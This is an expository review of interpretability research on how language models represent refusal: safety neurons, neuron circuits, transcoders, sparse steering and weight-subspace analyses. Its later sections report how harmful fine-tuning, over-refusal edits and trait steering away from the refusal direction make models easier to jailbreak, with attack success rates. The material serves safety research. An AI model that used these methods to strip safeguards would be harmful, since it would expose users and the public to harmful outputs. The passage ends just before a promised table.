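A refusal direction describes how refusal is represented in the hidden state, but it does not identify the components that produced it. Researchers study neurons to find those components. An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are units that the model computes with. Unlike SAE features, they need no trained dictionary, and their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. A researcher can therefore say that one neuron supplied a third of a layer's contribution to refusal, and check this by removing the neuron.

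None of this would help much if every behaviour depended on most of the neurons, as superposition suggests it might. The case for neurons therefore depends on experiments in which a small set of neurons accounts for most of a behaviour. Researchers have reported such sets for hallucination and for models' remarks about being tested, but the most detailed early study was on what safety training changes.

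### Which neurons safety training changes

Chen and colleagues began with the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which had learned only to continue text. They fine-tuned each one on conversations between people and chatbots, then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely. The preferred replies were the less harmful ones. For each base model, this produced a fine-tuned model and a safety-aligned model with the same neurons.

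To find the neurons that differed most, they had the fine-tuned model reply to 200 prompts and then ran both models over the same replies. If neuron j has activation aⱼ(t) in the fine-tuned model and bⱼ(t) in the aligned model at token t, and there are T reply tokens in all, its change score is

sⱼ = √[ (1/T) Σ (aⱼ(t) − bⱼ(t))² ]

Squaring keeps increases and decreases from cancelling. Running both models on the same text keeps a neuron from scoring highly just because the two models wrote different words.

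A high score shows only that a neuron changed, so the team tested whether these changes made the model safer. They patched activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at every step of generation, adding neurons in order of their change scores. Patching about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the aligned model's safety performance. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The table gives average cost scores on two sets of harmful prompts, where lower means safer. The last column is calculated from the other three.

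| Model | Prompts | Fine-tuned | Patched | Aligned | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma 7B | HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

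The 90% figure appears to compare the patched score with the aligned score, which overstates the effect of patching in Gemma. Its patched score of −12.6 on BeaverTails is 93% of −13.6, but the fine-tuned model had already reached −8.2 without any patching. Patching 20,000 neurons recovers between 71% and all of the improvement from the fine-tuned model to the aligned one. That is still a large effect for so few neurons, and perplexity barely changed, staying at 5.4 in Llama 2 and rising by 0.1 in the other two models.

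Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. When the team patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons further down the ranking, the effect faded quickly. The changes were concentrated in a small share of neurons. In Llama 2, only 876, about one in 400, had a change score above 0.1. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

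The same neurons can be used to predict whether a reply will be harmful before the model writes it. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BeaverTails, using the activations of 1,500 of these neurons at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy on four other datasets averaged 79.4%.

It is much less clear what these neurons do. Converting a neuron's write vector into scores for output tokens shows which words the neuron promotes. The top safety neurons in Llama 2 promoted food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Chen and colleagues say they have identified which neurons matter but not how those neurons exert their influence.

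MLP neurons also cannot be the whole mechanism. *From Detection to Refusal* points out that a neuron operates on the hidden state of a single token, so it cannot compare tokens. It can respond to a harmful word such as "kill" at its own position, but whether the word refers to a person or a computer process depends on other words, and attention has to bring that information in. On this account, safety neurons transform and stabilise a signal that is already in the hidden state.

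### What the training method decided in advance

Chen and colleagues did both stages of training with (IA)³, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns a multiplier for each activation. They applied it only to the MLP layers, so after training each layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ mⱼaⱼwⱼ

where mⱼ is the learned multiplier for neuron j. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 neurons, so training set 352,256 numbers, about 0.005% of what full fine-tuning would adjust. There was a good reason for this choice. Each neuron keeps its input weights and write vector, so neuron j is the same unit before and after training, and comparing its activations makes sense.

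But it also means that the safety training could only rescale MLP neurons and could not change the attention weights. Patching every neuron would have reproduced the aligned model exactly, however safety works in ordinary models. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that safety training normally acts through MLP neurons rather than attention, where Zhao and colleagues found most of their safety neurons. However, (IA)³ did not guarantee that patching 3–6% of the neurons would be enough.

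This result may show only that 20,000 activations are enough to transmit safe behaviour, while many more neurons help to produce it. A patched activation from a late layer reflects all the rescaling in earlier layers. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in deep layers, so patching them also brings in the effects of changes to neurons outside the set. A stricter test would keep the safety-trained multipliers for the chosen neurons, reset the others to their earlier values and run the model without patching.

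The weakness described earlier is especially serious for this random control, because Chen and colleagues chose neurons solely by how much their activations changed. Patching blocks of neurons lower in the ranking does not solve the problem, since their activations also changed less than those of the chosen neurons. The results could mean that the chosen neurons have a special role in safety, or only that larger activation changes have larger effects.

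Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what full fine-tuning would do. They cite an earlier study in which DPO left the parameters of many toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppressed their activations. That is some reason to expect a similar result from full fine-tuning, though the study used GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

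Training a model to be safe often makes it less helpful, an effect known as the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues looked for its cause by repeating their procedure with seven preference datasets, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. In Llama 2, the neurons that changed most in safety training were largely those that changed most in helpfulness training. The neuron rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlated much less with those for safety and helpfulness.

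About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and the helpfulness list. The team patched those neurons in the safety-trained model with activations from the helpfulness-trained one, then did the reverse. The table shows how the scores changed. A higher cost score means lower safety. The two scores come from different scoring models, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Model | Activations patched in from | Change in cost | Change in helpfulness |
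|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness-trained model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safety-trained model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpfulness-trained model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety-trained model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Helpfulness-trained model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Safety-trained model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Every patch improved either safety or helpfulness and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because the two require different activations of the same neurons.

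This is a plausible explanation, but (IA)³ may exaggerate the conflict because it gives each neuron a single multiplier for all prompts. If a neuron's best multiplier is 0.5 for refusing harmful requests and 1.5 for helping with harmless ones, training has to compromise. Full fine-tuning could change the neuron's input weights so that it activates weakly on harmful requests and strongly on harmless ones. An ordinary model might therefore use the same neurons for both purposes with a smaller tax.

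### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Twenty thousand neurons are a small share of a model but too many to examine one by one. Arora and colleagues found much smaller sets by studying a simpler behaviour. Their benchmark tests subject-verb agreement rather than safety. The model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars".

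Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues use it to turn the faithfulness test into a number for a circuit C:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) comes from the full model, m(C) from the circuit alone and m(∅) from a run with every unit set to its average. The ideal value is 1. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit removed instead of kept, so its ideal value is 0. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

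Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. One was to measure "neurons" at the MLP's output, where the units are hidden-state coordinates. If a circuit needs only one neuron, but that neuron's write vector has sizeable entries in most of the 4,096 coordinates, the same circuit needs thousands of units when measured at the output. This probably explains the earlier hundredfold difference in size, which Arora and colleagues tentatively attribute to the activations' privileged basis. They also found more extreme scores among the activations, so a few top-ranked units account for more of the total effect.

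The other choice was the method for ranking neurons. Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and each would need its own run. A common shortcut estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect of changing a to a′ ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. This gradient is noisy in deep networks. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between a and a′, but this takes more computation and is still imprecise.

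Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the shortcut but replaces the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) traces effects backwards while holding the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the nonlinear part of the activation function at their values for that input. The model's forward computation doesn't change, and only the scores are approximate.

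Gated MLPs need one more correction. The activation function in Llama models multiplies its input z by a factor s(z) between 0 and 1. If a neuron's gate input is 2 and its up input is 3, then s(2) is about 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. With 0.88 frozen, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives

2 × (0.88 × 3) + 3 × (0.88 × 2) = 10.56

which is twice the activation. Every gated MLP along a path would double the score again. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product, and the total comes out at 5.28.

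Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts, RelP and ordinary gradients, with activation patching on a task where the model has to work out who received an object. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by patching was 0.956 for RelP scores and 0.006 for ordinary gradient scores. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual neurons.

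With integrated gradients, neuron circuits for agreement were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The difference disappeared with RelP, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 models.

Circuits of equal size can still differ in quality. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured consistency in Gemma 2 2B, meaning how stable a circuit is from one example of a task to the next. SAE circuits were more consistent than neuron circuits on five of six tasks, but they were no more specific to their task.

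Arora and colleagues also studied a question that takes two steps of reasoning: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 by hand, using automatic descriptions of what activates each one. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state. One group, labelled "state", had no effect on the top answer.

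Neuron researchers would like to explain refusal in the same way, by naming each part and showing what happens without it. Refusal is harder to explain than the recall of a capital city because it has no single short answer, and nobody knows in advance what its intermediate steps should be.

### Groups of neurons that recur

These studies choose a task first, which assumes that the model's computations match human categories. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead grouped neurons before asking what each group did. They scored how important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were on ten million passages of text, linked neurons that were important together more often than chance would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the network of links into small communities.

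The researchers tested the communities on new text, using KL divergence to measure how far an edit shifted the model's next-token predictions, with zero meaning no shift. A community passed if removing it shifted the predictions by at least 0.7, but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers instead shifted them by at most 0.2. The researchers always left 17 neurons across the model in place because they are important on so much text.

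The six neurons in one community, spread across six layers, promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing these six gave a median shift of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median shift of 0.053.

But removing any one of the six had almost no effect, with the average shift staying between 0.06 and 0.07 even without the neuron that did best alone. Removing that neuron and one other raised the shift to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. In a different community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37. Single-neuron tests can therefore detect some mechanisms and miss others, and safety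 neurons could belong to either kind of mechanism.

The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This falls well short of explaining the whole model, although the researchers note that their method may have missed some communities. Most of those they found handle fixed phrases, formatting and the suppression of particular words. The study used a base model and text from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematics, so it was unlikely to find a community for refusal.

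### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Transcoders provide some evidence for treating neurons as units. They are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If neurons were the wrong units, these features should not resemble them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that closely matched a single neuron in both what activated them and what they output. In late layers, these "neuron features" typically made up about half of all feature activity.

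Neuron features also seem to be the most reliable part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. In nearly every configuration, most of the recurring features were neuron features. Only about 22,000 features recurred in a dictionary of a million, which is close to the 20,480 units in the MLP it imitated, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A second test compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. Neuron features alone matched the MLP as well as the whole transcoder did (a similarity of about 0.3), while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

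Transcoders still did better on some things, such as specific two-word phrases, for which they had features in 75.6% of cases tested and neurons had almost none. Neuron features were also rare in early layers. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at weaker activations neurons responded to a mixture of things. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner feature for the colour. Superposition predicts this, so it remains a problem for interpreting neurons, though the study narrows it. Weak activations could matter for safety because a weakly active neuron may still contribute to refusal.

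Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied a behaviour more relevant to safety, the expressions of distress that Gemma 3 27B can produce after a user repeatedly rejects it. They found neurons that respond to apology and distress, but they had used a language model to select candidates with those meanings, so it is unsurprising that the result looks coherent.

Another option is to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks then often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. However, making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, and training a new model does not help anyone who needs to edit an existing one.

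### Steering with a few dozen units

Directions usually work well for steering, since adding one vector changes the whole hidden state at once. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few small changes could steer as well. Their "neurons" are coordinates of attention-head outputs rather than MLP neurons, taken before the model projects those outputs into the hidden state.

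Their method, DSI, teaches a model a task without giving it instructions or examples. For each unit i, the researchers compute dᵢ, its average activation on prompts with ten worked examples minus its average on prompts with none. The edit adds sᵢdᵢ to the unit's activation, where sᵢ sets the strength. The method first estimates each unit's effect from gradients, adjusted much as in RelP, and gives the n most promising units a strength of 1 and all others 0. It then improves the strengths step by step, re-estimating the effects with the current edit in place and swapping units in and out, using at most n at a time.

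The repeated estimates are needed because edits interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x along two branches and multiplies them, so the output is x². If an experimenter adds δ₁ before the branches split and δ₂ on one branch afterwards, the output becomes

(x + δ₁ + δ₂)(x + δ₁)

If x, δ₁ and δ₂ all equal 1, the first edit alone raises the output from 1 to 4, the second alone raises it from 1 to 2, and both together raise it to 6. The separate gains of 3 and 1 add up to 4, but the combined gain is 5. Ranking units by their separate effects misses the extra 1. In Llama 3.2 3B, some units with high estimated effects made the correct answer less likely.

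The team compared DSI with function vectors, which combine the average outputs of important attention heads into one vector for the hidden state. They used 12 tasks, six in which the answer is in the prompt (such as picking the fruit from a list) and six in which it is not (such as naming a country's capital). The table gives average accuracy. The team could not apply function vectors directly to Gemma 3.

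| Model | Answer in prompt? | No edit | Function vector, best layer | 64 units, no refinement | 64 units, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 28% | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2% | 57% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Yes | 3% | 43% | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | 4% | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 12% | – | 74% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1% | – | 72% | 86% |

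Between 1 and 64 units, less than 0.1% of those available, were typically enough to make the model perform a task, often as accurately as if it had seen ten examples.

The comparison favours DSI in one respect, because DSI tunes its edit to get the right answers on training examples, whereas a function vector is an average that is not tuned for the task. Ernst and colleagues also ran DSI on AxBench, which tests whether steering can bring a given concept into open-ended replies while keeping them coherent and relevant. DSI did about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many units as the hidden state has coordinates (2,304 or 3,584). Cutting the number to 1,024 made little difference, but smaller sets steered less well. A few units can therefore match a good dense vector on short tasks, but DSI needs many more to do its best on open-ended text, which is closer to refusal.

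DSI's edits are also sparse only in the number of units they change. The projection from head outputs to the hidden state is linear, so in Llama and Qwen, adding fixed amounts to a few units in one layer is exactly the same as adding one fixed vector to the hidden state, and that vector will usually be dense. DSI differs from ordinary steering in how it finds the vectors and in spreading them over many layers. When DSI was restricted to one layer, small sets of units did much worse, though sets of 64 or more could still work.

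These units also do not form a privileged basis, because no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of a head's output separately. If the same search worked equally well on rotated coordinates, its success would show that steering needs only a few well-chosen numbers, not that the model uses those particular units.

Ernst and colleagues examined the AxBench sets, each of 256 units, for 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, ranging from points of grammar to broad themes. They found that 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so these units made up at least a quarter of each set on average. They suggest that the shared units help express concepts in general. A set found for refusal alone could contain a similar share of general-purpose units, and identifying them would require comparing it with sets for other behaviours.

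## The case that safety has no separate location

The neurons and directions described so far all affect refusal, but nobody has shown that any of them affects only refusal. Most of Chen and colleagues' safety neurons, for example, were also helpfulness neurons. Some researchers conclude that there is no separate safety component. A model that refuses to help with a crime has to understand the request, foresee what an answer would be used for and write a suitable reply, and it needs the same abilities for harmless requests. Safety training only has to change how the model uses these abilities. Gradient descent adjusts whichever weights lower the training loss, whether or not other tasks depend on them.

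If safety has no separate location, switching from neurons to directions or SAE features will not help isolate it, because each will mix safety with something else. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing how different kinds of training change a model's weights, and by editing refusal and looking for damage elsewhere.

### Comparing weight updates

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, even if the new data is harmless. Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies a few directions in weight space, and that a developer could protect those directions during later training. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

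For each weight matrix, they computed the alignment update, which is the matrix in the released chat model minus the matrix in the base model. They then fine-tuned the chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which gave a useful update and a harmful update. A singular value decomposition splits any such update into simple parts, ordered by size:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

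Part i responds to inputs along vᵢ and writes its output along uᵢ. The team took the first k output directions of the alignment update and kept only the part of each later update that lay within them. If those directions were special to safety, they should contain more of the harmful update than of the useful one. Instead, the share of each update's squared size that they contained grew steadily with k at the same rate for both updates, and random directions gave the same rate.

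The top alignment directions did matter more for behaviour. The table shows how much of each fine-tune's effect remained when the team kept only the top half of the directions or a random half from the same decomposition. The percentages are calculated from GSM8K accuracy and a judge's harmfulness ratings from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths gain, top half | Maths gain, random half | Added harmfulness, top half | Added harmfulness, random half |
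|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any change in these directions has a large effect, good or bad. The table mostly supports this inference, but in four of the five models the top half's advantage is larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. In Llama 2 7B, the advantage is 31 percentage points for harmfulness and 10 for mathematics. The alignment directions may be somewhat more important for safety than for mathematics, but the evidence is weak because the two scales are not comparable and some of the mathematics gains are tiny (7 points in total for Qwen 2.5 7B).

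A second experiment was closer to a practical defence. The team fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the top alignment directions from the resulting update. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced harmfulness about as fast but lowered mathematics scores faster. A developer using this defence would lose usefulness without gaining any extra safety.

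### A general learning subspace

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere other than in the top alignment directions. To look for one, the team compared the updates in pairs. For each update, they took the smallest set of top output directions that held a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are those directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

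where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space average max(k₁, k₂)/d. In ten dimensions, two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, compared with 0.2 for random planes.

Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change a model's safety in opposite directions. If both act on a dedicated safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. Ponkshe and colleagues found that this pair never overlapped most in any layer of the five models they tested. The useful and harmful updates typically did. When they replaced the chat models with base models that they had trained only on safe replies, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. Because all the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, they conclude that the shared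 directions form a general learning subspace, which training uses whatever the task. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had made safe with DPO.

The set-up may explain part of the first result. The useful and harmful fine-tunes started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training. A shared set-up cannot explain the overlap between the safety and mathematics updates, which had different starting points.

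### What the overlap test can miss

The overlap measure uses only the output directions uᵢ and ignores the input directions vᵢ. This matters most for the down projection, the matrix that holds the neurons' write vectors. Suppose safety training adds a vector u to neuron 1's write vector, and mathematics training adds the same u to neuron 2's. Both updates have the output direction u, so their overlap is 1, even though they changed different neurons. High overlap therefore doesn't rule out that safety and mathematics use separate neurons.

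The team also compared hidden states, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful material. The mathematics prompts sometimes overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. But this test, too, compares only the largest directions, and harmful and harmless prompts may differ along a smaller one. For example, if harmless prompts have hidden states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmful prompts have (10, −1) and (−10, −1), the top direction of both groups is the first axis, so their overlap is 1 even though the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

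The paper's conclusion that safety is not linearly separable is therefore stronger than its evidence. The experiments better support a narrower claim in an appendix, that a direction can control refusal in one model at one layer without belonging to a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training. Ponkshe and colleagues also say they tested only linear subspaces. They could have missed a mechanism that depends on a combination of conditions, such as a neuron that activates only when a request is both detailed and dangerous.

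### Amplifying a refusal feature

Editing experiments test more directly whether refusal can be changed without changing other things. SAE features looked like good candidates for such an edit because SAEs are meant to undo superposition. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They tested which features active during one refusal increased refusals on other prompts, and chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect. They then fixed its activation at 10 or 12 and compared the results with those from a system prompt that told the model to consider safety.

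| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks succeeding | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model more robust to attacks but reduced its accuracy on questions unrelated to safety. At the higher setting, MMLU accuracy fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The model gave wrong answers to the benchmark questions rather than refusing them, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

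This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that refusal and general ability rely on the same mechanisms, because accuracy fell by a similar amount or more when O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy. One steered reply credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers concluded that the losses come from this way of steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability. A feature is normally inactive on most tokens, so fixing its activation at 10 adds nearly the same large vector to every hidden state, including those in the middle of an arithmetic problem. They saw the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU from 68% to 59%.

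Later work made the edit more selective. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that amplifying refusal is not enough if the features that support a harmful answer stay active. Their method lets the unedited model begin its answer, uses gradients to find the SAE features that contribute most to that beginning, and sets those features to zero while the model writes its final reply. It also boosts a fixed set of refusal features, but only for the first few tokens.

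Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful answers to 90.3% of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. An adapted version of the 2024 method reduced this to 65.0%, but only 2.3% of the replies were coherent refusals and 19.0% were broken text. REINS reduced harmful answers to 26.3% and raised coherent refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%. But it also lowered scores from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

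Nearly all of this loss disappeared when the team added a gate. The gate measures how closely a prompt's SAE features match those of known harmful prompts and leaves the model unedited if the match is weak. MMLU-Pro recovered to 49.9% and GPQA to 40.0%, while harmful answers stayed at 26.7%. This result is useful for deploying a model, but it is weak evidence about where refusal is located. The gate separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the edit may be as disruptive as before whenever it is applied. The test also favoured large improvements, because Ding and colleagues had revised the prompts until this model usually answered them. Both of their main models were base models without the usual safety training.

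### Side effects on other behaviour

An edit to refusal may do most of its damage outside what MMLU tests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark from 17 datasets to find out. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to increase harmful compliance, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then measured everything they had not tried to change:

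entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

Here yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring makes an unintended improvement count as much as an unintended harm.

Reasoning was hardly affected, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong a conversation, were much more sensitive. In the most extreme case, performance on one of them degraded by 76%, but average entanglement for the most affected category was a little over 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models.

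The direction of the side effects was hard to predict. Making models comply with harmful requests consistently made them more sycophantic, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it had almost no effect on explicit bias or moral judgement. It made two models less likely to distort an opinion they had been asked to rephrase. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.

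Some of these effects may occur because the behaviours are related, not because they share components. A model that agrees to more requests will probably agree with more opinions too, even if different parts of it handle the two. Side effects also varied with the method. When the team steered Llama 3.1 8B against unsupported factual claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while another increased them. If two edits with the same aim have opposite side effects, at least one of those effects must depend on the edit.

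Siu and colleagues by default discarded any edit that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on selected prompts reduced it again, but not reliably. Even with this precaution, steering Llama 3.1 8B against one kind of hallucination left it more biased and partly jailbroken.

### Reducing over-refusal

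The benchmark tested behaviours other than the target, but an edit can pass every ordinary test of refusal and still fail when someone attacks the model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied this in edits meant to stop models from rejecting harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked whether each edit preserved general ability, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests after a jailbreak prompt.

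They tried five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, adapting each method to preserve genuine refusals. Most edits passed the first two checks. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the difference in means raised compliance with harmless but alarming questions from 84% to 92%, and only lowered the share of safe replies to plainly harmful requests from 97% to 93%. But the share of safe replies to jailbreak prompts fell from 55% to 27%. Robustness to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Goyal and Daumé report the same failure of robustness for steering against hallucinations.

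In Goyal and Daumé's plots of the hidden states, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly harmful requests did. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer borderline requests will therefore also affect harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt.

Editing a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can also make it answer harmful ones, even if refusal has a perfectly separate location. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of the hidden state along a refusal direction exceeds 1, and nothing else uses this direction. A plainly harmful request scores 3, a disguised harmful request scores 1.2, and a harmless question about a prop knife scores 1.1. Subtracting 0.3 from every score lets the model answer the prop-knife question and still refuse the plainly harmful request, which now scores 2.7. But the disguised request falls to 0.9,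 so the model answers it too. The scores of the two borderline requests are too close together, and finding a unit more specific to refusal would not separate them.

One of the five methods was designed to avoid the problem by making the over-refusal direction orthogonal to the direction for genuine refusal. It still made all four models easier to jailbreak, by 9 to 25 points. Experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that directions that are orthogonal at the point of an edit can still affect each other in later layers.

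### Crude edits or shared machinery

Most of these editing results could instead mean that the edits are crude and that a better one would leave other behaviours alone. The best test so far used steering vectors that were not meant to affect safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them 100 harmful requests. Depending on the trait, the share of successful attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 towards self-awareness raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, even without a jailbreak prompt.

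The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems, which sounds risky, made models harder to jailbreak. The angle between the trait vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed how quickly attack success rose with steering strength:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

where ASR(m) is the percentage of attacks that succeed when they add m times the vector. With one type of jailbreak, the correlation between this slope and the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks easier. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, there was no such relationship.

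The effect was strongest in the largest model. In Qwen 2.5 32B, lowering the cosine by 0.1 was associated with about 19 more percentage points of attack success per unit of steering, compared with about 4 in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with refusal. But the cosine does not depend on a vector's length, and the same multiple of a longer vector moves the hidden state further along the refusal direction. If larger models have longer vectors, that could explain part of the trend.

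Removing the refusal component from each trait vector helped only partly, which suggests that overlap with refusal is not the whole problem. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore searched for a better direction to project out of each vector.

The search favoured directions whose removal made the steered model more likely to use refusal words on harmful prompts. Removing them also had to keep the effect on the trait close to the original and avoid extra refusals of harmless prompts. The team tested corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven attack conditions, three of which used attacks not used in the search. The table gives the average and worst-case percentages of attacks that succeeded.

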